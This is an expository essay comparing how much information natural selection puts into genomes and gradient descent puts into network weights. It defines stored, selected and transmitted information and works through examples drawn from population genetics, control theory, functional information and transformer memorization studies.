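# Stored, selected and transmitted information in evolution and neural network training

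## Genomes, network weights and what a bit measures

Natural selection and gradient descent both build working systems from feedback. Selection shapes genomes through differences in how many offspring organisms leave, while gradient descent shapes neural networks through many small numerical corrections. Because each process stores its result as a string of symbols, either a genome or a file of numbers, biologists, physicists and AI researchers have compared the two in bits, the unit of information theory.

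The comparisons rank the two processes in opposite orders. According to *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, gradient descent has a much wider bottleneck for what it can learn, because selection on our hominid ancestors could learn only a handful of bits per generation. Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, conclude that the information processed over the whole history of natural selection is vastly larger than the training sets of AI. These claims don't strictly contradict each other, since they count different things. (Lloyd and Reilly count the chemical bonds that living things have made and broken, and set that beside a number of bits of text.)

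### How selection changes a genome

A genome can be treated as a long sequence of four letters, A, C, G and T, which stand for the four chemical bases of DNA. Organisms copy this sequence when they reproduce, sometimes with errors. These errors, called mutations, may swap one letter for another, or delete or duplicate a whole stretch. Most mutations make no difference or do harm. Natural selection occurs when variants differ in fitness, meaning the number of offspring their carriers can expect to leave. The fitter variant tends to become more common, but this isn't certain, because populations are finite and some carriers of a good variant die young by chance. The resulting random changes in frequency, called drift, can eliminate a useful variant or spread a useless one through the whole population. In sexual species, recombination assembles each offspring's genome from stretches of both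 parents' DNA, so good mutations from separate lineages can end up in one individual.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, simulated about the smallest case that shows these forces, without recombination. Their population has 40 members and one position in the genome with two possible variants. One variant gives 5 percent higher fitness and starts as a single copy, and mutation switches between the two at a rate of 0.005. With selection, the fitter variant usually becomes more common, though its path differs from run to run. Without selection, its frequency changes at random. After 500 generations the statistics have roughly settled, but the fitter variant still does not dominate completely. It has only become more probable than it would be under neutral evolution, which is evolution by mutation and drift without fitness differences.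 Selection has therefore shifted a probability distribution, and Hledík and colleagues measure its effect by that shift.

### How training changes weights

A neural network turns an input into an output by a great many multiplications and additions, and the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are its weights. A network typically starts with random weights, as Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, explains, and training then changes them so that its predictions improve. This requires a loss, a single number that is larger the worse the network's outputs are. For every weight, calculus gives the slope of the loss: how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. A gradient step moves each weight a short way downhill,

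w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Take a toy network with one weight and the loss (w − 3)². At w = 0 the loss is 9 and the slope is −6, so with η = 0.1 the step takes w to 0.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. A real training run does the same for all the weights at once, over and over, on small batches of data. Selection has nothing like the slope. It acts on whole organisms, and a letter of DNA prospers or vanishes along with whatever else its carriers happen to have.

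Large language models get most of their data in pretraining, where they learn to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, gives the example of the words "The sky is". An untrained model might assign "blue" a probability of 0.001 percent. The next word in the text is "blue", so the gradient step strengthens the connections that made "blue" more likely.

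In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces a whole attempt, perhaps a long chain of reasoning that ends in an answer, and a checker gives it a reward, often just pass or fail. Training then makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely. If RL were used to teach a model to complete "The sky is", the model would output "halcyon" and receive only the signal that this was wrong, then do the same with "serendipity", and so on through a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens.

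### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

The idea that information has a unit goes back to *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948), which treats a message as one choice from a set of possible messages and takes the logarithm as the natural measure of that choice. If the logarithm is base two, the unit is the bit. A relay with two stable positions can store one bit, and N relays can store N bits because they have 2ᴺ possible states. A letter of DNA has four possibilities, so it can store two bits.

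That is capacity, a maximum. How much a source of symbols really produces depends on how predictable it is. An outcome of probability p carries −log₂ p bits of surprise, and **entropy** is the average surprise:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none. A DNA letter has an entropy of 2 bits if all four letters are equally likely, and 1.75 bits if their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Shannon proved that a long run of N symbols, each with entropy H, almost always belongs to a set of about 2 to the power NH typical sequences, so a thousand letters from the uneven source need about 1,750 bits to write down instead of 2,000. English is far more predictable than this DNA source. Shannon estimated that it is roughly half redundant, counting only structure that reaches across about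 eight letters.

Entropy is a property of a probability distribution, so a single sequence has no entropy until someone specifies what else it might have been and how likely each alternative was. This is easy to forget with genomes, because we usually have only one history to look at.

The same formulas show how feedback differs between pretraining and RL. When the model gives "blue" a probability of one in 100,000, the correct label carries 16.6 bits of surprise. A pass-or-fail verdict on a guess with that chance of success has an entropy of about 0.0002 bits, because failure was nearly certain. The entropy of such a verdict is at most 1 bit, when success and failure are equally likely. The philosopher Toby Ord draws the same contrast in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, where he says that pretraining offers a token's worth of information for every token. Beren (2026),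 in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, agreed with this reasoning at first but was then puzzled that RL kept succeeding even though one binary reward can cover an attempt hundreds of thousands of tokens long.

One problem is that these figures measure the raw feedback that reaches the optimizer, not how much of it the weights retain or how useful it is. Patel's own example is "Bob's favorite color is". The next word may be quite surprising, and the model gets a gradient step from it, but it can learn nothing general from that word.

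The second quantity compares two distributions. The **Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence** of p from q is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)].

If q is a fair coin and p is a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the divergence is 0.53 bits. It is zero when the distributions match and never negative. Chodrow (2017), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, explains it as a rate of surprise. You believe a very large deck has equal numbers of each suit, but someone has removed all the black cards. The divergence is 1 bit per card, and if the deck were as you believed, the chance of drawing 100 red cards in a row would be about 1 in 10³⁰. The same calculation applies to DNA. If selection leaves only A and G at a position where all four letters would otherwise be equally likely, the divergence is 1 bit. If it leaves only A, the divergence is 2 bits, which is why Hledík and colleagues count 2n bits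 when selection fixes n letters.

The answer depends on q, the reference distribution. If mutation alone already produced A and G 40 percent of the time each, a position where selection leaves just A and G, equally common, would have a divergence of only 0.32 bits. For genomes the usual reference is neutral evolution, and for networks the obvious candidate is random initialization. If the reference is uniform, entropy equals its maximum, log₂ of the number of possibilities, minus the divergence. Weights complicate this because they are mathematically continuous. Chodrow points out that the usual entropy formula for continuous quantities can give negative values, and that its result changes with the coordinates used to describe the same distribution. The divergence is never negative and does not depend on the coordinates.

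**Mutual information** is about two variables, and measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) = −Σ p(x,y) log₂ p(x|y).

The second term is the average entropy of X that remains once Y is known. Suppose I flip a fair coin and a clerk writes down the result. If the clerk is always right, the mutual information between the coin and the note is 1 bit. If the clerk writes heads or tails at random, it is zero. If the clerk is wrong one time in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. This matches the number for the biased coin because mutual information is the average KL divergence of your belief after reading the note from your belief before, and here the note changes a 50–50 belief into a 90–10 one.

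### Three things a bit can count

A bit can measure storage space. Dwarkesh relies on this sense in *The data black hole at the center of AI* when he rejects the idea that evolution was humanity's pretraining, arguing that the genome is too small to store the parameters.

A bit can also measure a halving of possibilities. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, imagines two parents with sixteen children, of whom two survive to reproduce, and counts this as 3 bits of selection pressure because one eighth of the children survive. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky applies the idea to any process that produces good outcomes. The number of bits is minus the base-two logarithm of the probability that a random draw would do at least as well. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, getting the second-best of eight outcomes is worth 2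 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good.

In the third sense, information is reduced uncertainty about something else. Selection makes organisms fit their surroundings, so we can often learn something about an environment by examining its organisms, and vice versa, as *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) notes. In *Evaluating evolution as a learning algorithm*, Miller-Dickson, Rose and colleagues (2022) treat the environment as the sender on a communication channel and the population as the receiver, which has to identify the superior genotype. They also built a Bayesian procedure that found the answer faster than their standard model of selection and drift, but its uncertainty fluctuated more. I take this as a reason not to assume that selection keeps all the available information.

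In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky inferred a limit on how much of the genome could be meaningful from a limit on selection pressure. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in the comments that this confused two senses of information. He compared the genome to a program in which a programmer sets at most K bits, while the rest comes from random additions and mechanical consequences of earlier code. The finished program could contain far more than K useful bits. Yudkowsky replied that the two counts stay close because each letter that matters needs selection to protect it from copying errors, but he accepted that a gene can be duplicated and then modified, leaving more meaningful DNA than the information that went into it. An addendum to the essay withdrew the specific calculation after a simulation failed to match it. Aaronson was right to distinguish the two senses, and the distinction does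 not depend on that calculation.

It helps to have separate names.

- **Stored information** is what a genome or weight file holds, given either as capacity or as entropy.
- **Selected information** is how improbable the configuration found, or one at least as good, would be under a stated reference distribution.
- **Transmitted information** is the mutual information between the environment or training data and the resulting genome or weights.

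These quantities constrain one another, but a made-up case shows that they can differ. Consider a stretch of ten DNA letters in many separate populations, each living in one of four equally common habitats. The reference distribution makes all 4¹⁰ sequences, about a million, equally likely. Only one sequence counts as good in a given habitat, and when there is selection, the population always ends up with that sequence.

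| What happens | Capacity | Entropy across populations | Selected, within a habitat | Transmitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No selection | 20 bits | 20 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| The same sequence wins in every habitat | 20 bits | 0 bits | 20 bits | 0 bits |
| Each habitat has its own winning sequence | 20 bits | 2 bits | 20 bits | 2 bits |

The second row ends in zero because those ten letters are the same everywhere, so reading them doesn't help in guessing which habitat a population came from, even though they could be vital to survival. Transmitted information depends on what the environment might have been, just as selected information depends on the reference distribution. If there were about a million equally likely habitats, one for each possible sequence, every entry in the last row would be 20 bits.

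## The three quantities defined and how they constrain one another

In every row of the table above, selected minus transmitted information equals capacity minus entropy. Both differences are 0 bits without selection, 20 bits when one sequence wins everywhere, and 18 bits when a different sequence wins in each habitat. The same equation holds for any configuration and any set of environments, as long as the reference distribution is uniform.

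### The identity

Let W be a configuration of n bits, such as a stretch of genome or a weight file, and let D be the environment or training data that shaped it. Both are random variables, because D could have been different and W depends on D and on chance in mutation, drift and training.

Start with a single environment d. Under a uniform reference, the KL divergence of a distribution is n minus its entropy, so selection in that environment is worth n − H(W|D=d) bits. The average over environments is

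selected = n − H(W|D).

Transmitted information is the mutual information between W and D:

transmitted = H(W) − H(W|D).

Both lines contain H(W|D), the uncertainty about W that remains for someone who knows the environment. It cancels when we subtract:

selected − transmitted = n − H(W).

The right-hand side, n − H(W), is itself a KL divergence. It measures how far the distribution of outcomes, pooled across all environments, departs from uniform. This is the part of the selected information that is common to every environment, though the winning sequences need not share a letter at any position. With four habitats and four winning sequences, the 18 common bits reflect only that about a million other sequences lose in all four habitats.

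Transmitted information can't exceed H(W) or H(D). It also can't exceed selected information, because a KL divergence can't be negative. Selected information can exceed transmitted information, as it did when one sequence won in every habitat. We can infer little about either quantity from entropy alone, since entropy is at its maximum both without selection and when every possible configuration wins in an equally common environment of its own.

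These quantities describe the whole configuration, so counting one position at a time can give the wrong answer. RNA, a single-stranded relative of DNA, folds up where its letters pair, mainly A with U and C with G. Suppose selection requires only that two particular positions form one of these pairs. All four letters still appear equally often at each position, so counting by position shows no selection. But only 4 of the 16 possible combinations remain, a reduction of 2 bits.

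### A hundred-bit example

Suppose that after selection or training, 60 of 100 bits are still uniformly random and 30 have the same values in every environment. The last 10 depend on the environment, and all 1,024 of their possible patterns are equally common.

The capacity is 100 bits. The entropy is 70 bits, because someone who doesn't know the environment can predict only the 30 shared bits. Someone who does know it is still uncertain about 60 bits, so the selected information is 100 − 60 = 40 bits and the transmitted information is 70 − 60 = 10 bits. The selected information is larger because it includes the 30 shared bits. A person could truthfully describe this file as containing 100, 70, 40 or 10 bits of information.

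Before any selection, the entropy was 100 bits, the highest it can be, and selection reduced it by 30 bits. Entropy therefore doesn't track adaptation. If it measured the information a genome has gained through selection, then selection would destroy information and a random genome would have the most. Entropy does measure how much space it takes to write down files from this source.

As with the habitats, the transmitted information depends on how many environments there are. If there are only four, all equally likely and each with its own pattern in those ten positions, the transmitted information falls to 2 bits and the entropy to 62 bits. The selected information is still 40 bits, but 38 of them now belong to the common part.

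### When the reference is not uniform

Mutation favors some letters over others, and engineers usually draw initial weights from a bell curve, so a uniform reference is rarely the right one. For any reference distribution q, the general rule is

average over D of D(p(W|D)‖q) = I(W;D) + D(p(W)‖q).

The expected divergence from the reference equals the mutual information plus the divergence of the pooled outcome from the reference. This follows from writing the ratio p(w|d)/q(w) as p(w|d)/p(w) times p(w)/q(w), taking logarithms, and averaging over all outcomes and environments. The first factor gives the mutual information and the second gives the other term.

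In one example, mutation alone sets a bit to 1 nine times in ten, half of the environments favor 1 and half favor 0, and selection always produces the favored value. Selection contributes 0.15 bits in environments that favor 1, since that outcome was already likely, and 3.32 bits in those that favor 0. The average is 1.74 bits, of which 1 bit is transmitted and 0.74 is the divergence of the pooled 50–50 outcome from the 90–10 reference. Unlike in the uniform case, selected information exceeds the storage capacity, and selection raises the entropy of the pooled outcome from 0.47 bits to 1.

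The reference affects only the last term, which is zero when q equals the pooled distribution. Transmitted information is therefore the smallest average any reference can give. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (Achille, Paolini and Soatto, 2019) proves this for trained weights. It also notes that computing the best reference is generally unrealistic, because it requires averaging over all the datasets someone might have trained on.

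*The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance* (2019) explains that other references turn the same formula into other well-known measures. A reference built from all computable distributions gives, up to a constant, the Kolmogorov complexity of the weights, which is the length of the shortest program that prints them. A reference that does not depend on the data, combined with a bell-shaped spread around the trained weights, leads to Fisher information, which measures how sharply a network's output distribution responds to small changes in its weights. Two researchers can therefore report very different values for "the information in the weights" of the same network and both be correct.

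### Random seeds and replays of evolution

H(W|D) requires a distribution of outcomes for a single environment, and a single run doesn't supply one. Training software computes its random numbers from a starting number, the seed. If the seed and the data are fixed, and the hardware does its arithmetic in a fixed order, training produces the same weights every time. H(W|D) is then zero and the selected information is n bits, even if training consisted of one tiny gradient step.

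The hundred-bit example shows what can go wrong. Perhaps the 60 coin-flip bits come from the seed alone. Or perhaps they come from the seed scrambled together with incidental details of the data, such as its typos. Averaged over seeds, the two cases look the same. With one known seed, they don't:

| Treatment of the seed | Entropy | Selected | Transmitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averaged over | 70 bits | 40 bits | 10 bits |
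| Fixed, and the 60 bits come from the seed alone | 10 bits | 100 bits | 10 bits |
| Fixed, and the 60 bits mix the seed with details of the data | 70 bits | 100 bits | 70 bits |

The last row assumes that the data vary enough to fill those 60 bits. Someone who knew the seed could in principle unscramble them and recover the typos, so 70 bits is a valid answer for one particular run. To find out what training does in general, we have to average over seeds, which is why Achille and colleagues treat the weights as a random function of the dataset when they define mutual information.

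They could do this calculation directly only for a toy model with one adjustable parameter. They picked a mean between −1 and 1, drew 100 noisy numbers around it, and trained the parameter to estimate the mean. Smaller batches, which make training noisier, reduced the mutual information between the data and the parameter.

In evolution, the seed corresponds to which mutations happened, which animals met, and which died in a flood. To average over it, we have to ask what would have evolved in the same environment with different accidents. Biologists can run such replays with bacteria in parallel flasks, but for mammals there has been only one run, so the distribution over replays must come from a model. The reference distribution has to start from the same ancestors as the replays, because every replay that begins with the first mammals inherits whatever those mammals already had, and later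 selection did not produce it.

### Counting everything at least as good

KL divergence needs the full distribution of outcomes. Yudkowsky's optimization power needs only one outcome w, a reference distribution q and a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worse to better:

optimization power = −log₂ q(outcomes ranked at least as high as w).

In the hundred-bit example, 2⁶⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible files are equally good in a given environment and the rest are worse, so the power is 40 bits. We count all the files that would have done as well as the one that turned up, because every individual file, including the useless ones, had the same probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. This leaves out the 60 bits that make no difference.

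*Measuring Optimization Power* describes the number as a measure of how surprised we would be to see an outcome this good if nothing were optimizing. On this view, a highly optimized object is also evidence that an optimizer exists.

Biochemists arrived at the same formula from a different direction. Hazen, Griffin and colleagues (2007), in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*, develop a measure that one of them, the biochemist Jack Szostak, had introduced in 2003. They choose a function x, such as binding a certain molecule, and a degree of function Eₓ, such as how tightly it binds. If F(Eₓ) is the fraction of all configurations that reach at least that degree, then

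functional information = −log₂ F(Eₓ).

It is zero for the lowest degree of function, since every configuration qualifies. It is largest when only one configuration reaches the highest degree of function, and then equals the number of bits needed to specify one configuration among all the possible ones. If no configuration can perform the function, it is undefined.

Their first illustration is a ten-letter message meant to bring a fire brigade to the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. FIREONMAIN would probably work, and so might misspelled versions. They guess that about 1,000 of the 26¹⁰ possible strings would succeed, which gives about 37 bits of functional information, against a capacity of 47 bits. A 22-letter message naming both streets in full would work whatever letters came after it, so each further letter adds 4.7 bits of capacity but no functional information.

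RNA is the best case for the measure, because chemists can make random RNA and test what it does. *Informational Complexity and Functional Activity of RNA Structures* (Carothers, Oestreich and colleagues, 2004) compared eleven RNAs that bind GTP, a small molecule that cells use as a source of energy, and measured how much information it took to specify each structure. According to Hazen and colleagues, binding GTP ten times as strongly took about 10 more bits, so such structures were about a thousand times rarer among random sequences.

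A full calculation requires knowing how well every possible configuration performs the function, and a laboratory pool may contain 10¹⁴ random strands. Hazen and colleagues therefore turned to Avida, a software world whose organisms are short computer programs. Roughly one in a thousand random programs about 100 instructions long could do at least one logical or arithmetic operation. That ability therefore corresponds to about 10 bits of functional information, in a program with a capacity of about 470 bits. In a sample of ten million longer programs, the number of times a program performed one chosen operation rose with functional information in jumps, some of which recurred whenever they repeated the experiment. They suggest that the jumps mark separate families of solutions, each with its own upper limit on performance. A sample of ten million programs can't show how rare something is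 once it is much rarer than one in ten million, so it can't measure functional information much above 23 bits.

If a process always lands somewhere in a set of good configurations, its KL divergence from the reference is at least its optimization power, which is −log₂ of the reference probability of that set. The two are equal only when the process spreads over the set in the same proportions as the reference. It does so in the hundred-bit example, where both are 40 bits. If an early accident shared by every replay had frozen the 60 idle bits at arbitrary values, the divergence would be 100 bits, but the optimization power would still be 40. Optimization power is therefore the better measure of how well adapted something is.

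Optimization power has its own defect at low values, because luck alone can produce them. Picking at random among eight ranked outcomes gives an average of 1.09 bits, and the average approaches 1.44 bits as the number of outcomes grows. The KL divergence is zero in both cases. A claim that a process achieved one or two bits of optimization in a single trial therefore means little.

### Choosing the reference and the ordering

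Suppose mutation alone gives each of the 30 shared bits its winning value nine times in ten. Those bits then contribute 4.6 bits of selected information instead of 30, and the total falls from 40 to 14.6. The transmitted information stays at 10 bits because its definition doesn't involve a reference.

The ordering can matter even more. For someone who cares only about the ten bits that vary with the environment, the same file represents 10 bits of optimization. It represents 100 bits if the ordering puts this exact file above all others, and 0 if the ordering puts it last. Hazen and colleagues make the same point about an RNA that speeds up one chemical reaction, which may have no functional information with respect to other reactions. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* allows "function" to be as broad as stability, and suggests that a sand dune could be ranked by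 how strong a disturbance it takes to disrupt it.

This freedom to choose the goal allows cheating. Someone could flip a coin 30 times, declare afterwards that the resulting sequence was the goal, and claim 30 bits of optimization. *Measuring Optimization Power* proposes counting the bits needed to describe the goal. Using that description to predict what happens must shorten the message that records the outcome by more bits than the description contains. For the coin, the net saving is zero at best, because the only way to state the goal is to list the 30 flips.

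In another objection, a commenter on that essay compared the measure to a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed by chance. If we knew that any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits, an outcome of only 10 bits would be evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 attempts. This is correct, so treating the measure as evidence of an optimizer also requires a probability distribution over what an optimizer would have done.

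Another commenter complained that the formula leaves out the number of trials. An exhaustive search gets the highest score, and so does a clever method that finds the same answer in a few steps. Someone else noted that reaching the top of a single hill can be as improbable as finding the highest of many peaks, but much easier. Yudkowsky answered that the measure isn't meant to describe a search space from the point of view of one search method, and that a problem can be easy for one method and hopeless for another. That is a fair defense of the definition, but it limits what a comparison can show. Natural selection and gradient descent could reach equally improbable configurations and so have the same optimization power, even if one needed far more search than the other.

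The measure also uses only the ranks of outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers someone who gets the second-best of three outcomes. Intuitively, this should count for more when the second is nearly as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst. The essay finds no satisfactory way to include the sizes of these differences. In one version, adding a terrible outcome that would never occur can push the score as low as you like. In another, doubling all the utilities doubles the number of bits, although it doesn't change what the agent would choose.

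The hardest objection concerns the reference itself. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagines two buttons, one that delivers the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but pressing the first counts as vastly more optimization. A taco is also easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert. A reference that reflects this has to contain most of what we know about how hard things are, which is close to what we wanted to measure. Yudkowsky suggests that people who say AI has made no progress are taking basic human competence as the reference, so anything a person finds obvious scores zero.

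Neutral evolution is a baseline for genomes, and random initialization is one for networks. Both are procedures that someone can run or simulate, but they don't remove every trace of past optimization. Selection has shaped the enzymes that copy DNA, and so the pattern of mutations, and engineers chose their initialization schemes because networks trained well from them.

### Whether observation limits optimization

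The alignment researcher John Wentworth once conjectured that observing k more bits allows a system at most k more bits of optimization. He measured optimization by giving the system a random goal and asking how much someone could learn about the goal from the outcome alone.

The conjecture holds in a small case. Suppose the outcome is 0 when the system's action matches a hidden random bit and 1 when it doesn't. A system that can't see the bit has no control over the outcome, which is a coin flip whatever it does. If the system can see the bit, it can choose either outcome, so observing 1 bit gives it 1 bit of control.

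Wentworth then found a counterexample. A channel carries a million-bit message only if the sender also supplies the correct random 50-bit password; otherwise the receiver gets only zeros. A sender who has to guess the password succeeds with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, so on average about a billionth of a bit gets through, while a sender who has seen it can transmit all million bits.

The identity still holds for this example. Let W be the outcome and D the message the sender wants to deliver. For the reference, suppose the sender guesses the password at random and sends a random message. Any particular message then arrives with probability 2⁻⁵⁰ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. With the password, the intended message arrives for certain, so the selected information is 1,000,050 bits. (This ignores the all-zero message, which looks the same as a failure.) The transmitted information, from intended message to outcome, is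 1,000,000 bits. The remaining 50 bits are the divergence of the pooled outcome from the reference, because the lock opens whatever the message is.

The password accounts for 50 bits, and the other million come from the message, which the sender already had. The password determined whether the message could get out. If we let D be the password instead, the transmitted information is zero, since the delivered message is the same whatever the password was. A bound on the information a process gets from one source therefore doesn't limit how improbable its results can be.

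There is a genuine limit, but it takes a different baseline. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, consider a system in an uncertain state X. A controller takes an action C, which may depend on an observation of X, and the system moves to a new state X′. The aim is to make X′ predictable. They prove that

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X;C),

where B is the largest reduction in entropy that a blind controller, one whose action doesn't depend on X, could achieve from any starting distribution.

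The proof goes one action at a time. Once a sighted controller has chosen an action c, it is in the same position as a blind controller facing only the states that would have led to c, so it can remove at most B more bits. Averaged over actions, this means that H(X′|C) is at least H(X|C) − B. Since H(X′) is at least H(X′|C), it is also at least H(X|C) − B. The total reduction in entropy, H(X) − H(X′), is therefore at most B plus the mutual information, H(X) − H(X|C).

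When the only actions are to flip a bit or leave it alone, B is zero, since neither action makes an unknown bit more predictable. Removing each bit of entropy then requires at least one bit of information from observation. A controller that misreads a bit equally likely to be 0 or 1 one time in ten has the same 0.53 bits of information as the error-prone clerk, and can reduce the entropy by that much.

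Suppose instead that a locked memory holds a million random bits, and an erase command works only with the right 50-bit password. A controller that knows the password removes a million bits of entropy, while a blind one removes about a billionth of a bit. This doesn't violate the limit, because B allows any starting distribution, including one where the password is always the same string. A blind controller that happened to use that string would erase everything, so B is a million bits and the limit is 1,000,050 bits. *Proof Explained*, a walk-through of the theorem, uses another guessing game to show that the inequality can fail if the blind controller must start from the same distribution as the sighted one.

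The inequality can also be far from tight. In one of that walk-through's examples, a computer picks a random five-bit string. It outputs all zeros if the player guesses the string, and otherwise outputs the string unchanged. A player who sees the first four bits and always guesses 1 for the fifth reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83. B is 1 bit in this game, so the 2.17-bit reduction implies only that the player had at least 1.17 bits of information, although the player actually had 4.

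Genetic drift is a blind process of this kind. It can reduce a population from many variants to one without any feedback from the environment, so a loss of variety within one population isn't evidence that anything was learned. Over many replays, each variant takes over in a fraction of them about equal to its original share of the population, so on average drift doesn't make any variant more probable.

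## How much a genome or weight file holds

The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, or bases. *The complete sequence of a human genome* gives 3.055 billion for all the chromosomes except the Y, which adds about 60 million. At two bits per base, the capacity is 6.2 billion bits, or 775 million bytes. People often give the size as three gigabytes because an ordinary text file uses a whole byte, 8 bits, for each A, C, G or T. Packing four letters into each byte shrinks that file to a quarter of its size without losing any information. DNA's second strand adds no capacity because each strand determines the other. Most human cells carry two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but these differ at only about one base in a thousand.

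The genome's entropy is lower than 6.2 billion bits because parts of it repeat, so most of one copy can be predicted from another. The regions that the complete sequence added include satellite arrays, in which a short sequence repeats many times, and long segments that are nearly identical to other segments.

### How much of the genome selection preserves

Function is a narrower measure than capacity or entropy, and how much of the genome counts as functional depends on the definition. About 80 percent of the genome shows biochemical activity in at least one test by ENCODE, a project that catalogs such activity. But a protein can bind to a stretch of DNA without affecting the organism. Evolutionary biologists usually look instead for constrained stretches, where selection removes mutations.

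Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014) measured constraint in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* by looking for stretches of DNA without insertions or deletions. They aligned the genomes of two mammals and measured the distances between successive insertions or deletions. If these mutations persisted at random, long uninterrupted stretches would be rare. Real genomes have more of these stretches than chance predicts, and the excess gives an estimate of how much DNA selection has protected in both lineages.

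The amount of constrained DNA detected depends on which species one compares. Humans share about 111 million constrained bases with horses but only 69 million with mice, whose lineage has accumulated more changes. Rands and colleagues concluded that functional DNA is gained and lost over time, and that half of the constrained sequence outside protein-coding regions turns over in roughly 130 million years. Extrapolating to the present, they estimated that 8.2 percent of the human genome is under selection (range 7.1 to 9.2 percent, or 220 to 286 million bases). The extrapolation assumes that the total amount of functional DNA has stayed constant.

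A newer estimate is somewhat higher. Christmas, Kaplow and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals*, aligned 240 species and found that at least 332 million human bases, about 10.7 percent, have changed less than repeats that evolve neutrally. They could identify 101 million of these individually. I wouldn't treat this as a correction to the 2014 figure. Ponting (2023) points out in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* that the method gave 239 to 367 million bases when centered on each of four other species, and that it ignored known variation in mutation rates along the genome.

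Variation among living people offers a separate check, because harmful variants tend to stay rare. *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans* (Di, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) infers from the share of rare variants that mutations are harmful in about 7 to 9 percent of the noncoding genome. The total is close to the estimates from other mammals, but the locations often differ. The 5 percent of noncoding sites that are most conserved across species contain fewer than a fifth of the harmful mutations.

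*An Upper Limit on the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* concludes that the functional share can't exceed 25 percent and is probably much lower. A mutation in a functional base can do damage, so a genome with more functional bases gives each child a larger number of harmful mutations. Parents then need more children for enough of them to survive and reproduce, but human fertility is limited.

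### Why a constrained base may carry less than two bits

If selection fully specified every base in the 8.2 percent of the human genome that it protects, those bases would carry about 510 million bits, or 64 megabytes. The real figure is lower because more than one letter would work at some positions, and knowing that selection protects a stretch of DNA doesn't tell us how many would work at each.

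Some DNA may need only the right length. *High Rate of Mutation and Efficient Removal by Selection of Structural Variants* describes a hypothetical spacer between an enhancer, which helps control a gene, and the promoter, where the cell starts reading it. Swapping letters in the spacer might do no harm, while inserting or deleting a piece would change the distance and could disrupt the gene. A method based on insertions and deletions would count a 100-base spacer as 100 constrained bases, even though its letters carry no information. (Its length would carry a few bits.)

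Protein-coding DNA also has spare capacity. Cells read it in groups of three letters, each specifying one amino acid, a building block of proteins. GC followed by any letter specifies alanine, so if selection depends only on the protein, specifying an alanine takes 4 bits instead of 6.

Selection may also make one letter more likely at a position without making it certain. Suppose that over many replays of evolution the favored letter appears there 70 percent of the time and the other three 10 percent each. Relative to a uniform reference, selection contributes 0.64 bits at that position. Such weak selection is common. Di and colleagues estimate that 79 to 85 percent of harmful noncoding mutations reduce fitness by between 1 part in 100,000 and 1 part in 1,000.

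That range covers nearly everything from no information to two bits. In a standard model with equal mutation rates, the favored letter is e⁴ᴺˢ times as common in the long run as each alternative, where N is the effective population size and s is the fitness advantage of one copy. If N is 10,000, a common figure for humans, then:

| Fitness advantage s | Favored letter relative to each alternative | Information at that base |
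| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.5 times as common | 0.02 bits |
| 1 in 10,000 | 55 times as common | 1.6 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | practically always present | 2 bits |

Weak selection can also make the estimate too low. Hledík and colleagues note that a single bit can be spread across many weakly selected positions, so bases that no test flags as constrained may still collectively hold some information. The figure of 510 million bits is therefore an upper limit for the constrained bases, but not strictly for the whole genome.

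### Memorizing random strings

A weight stored as a 16-bit number has a capacity of 16 bits. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of that capacity training can use. The experiment trained transformers, the standard architecture for language models, on random strings of 64 tokens. Each token was drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits, and each string carried 704 bits. No string helps to predict another, so a model can beat 1-in-2,048 odds on its training strings only by memorizing them. This rules out generalization, which the paper separates from memorization.

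The measurement treats the model as a compression program that stores a string x in about −log₂ p(x) bits, the string's surprise under the model's predictions. For n strings,

memorized bits = 704n − Σ [−log₂ p(x)].

An untrained model that assigns every token the same probability needs the full 704 bits to encode each string and has memorized nothing. If training raises the probability of every correct token to one half, encoding each string takes 64 bits, and the model has memorized the other 640.

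Morris and colleagues trained models with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters (adjustable numbers, usually weights) for a million steps on datasets of increasing size. The models memorized small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total memorized bits rose and then leveled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters reached about 25 million bits, enough for roughly 36,000 complete strings. Across model sizes, the plateau was near 3.6 bits per parameter.

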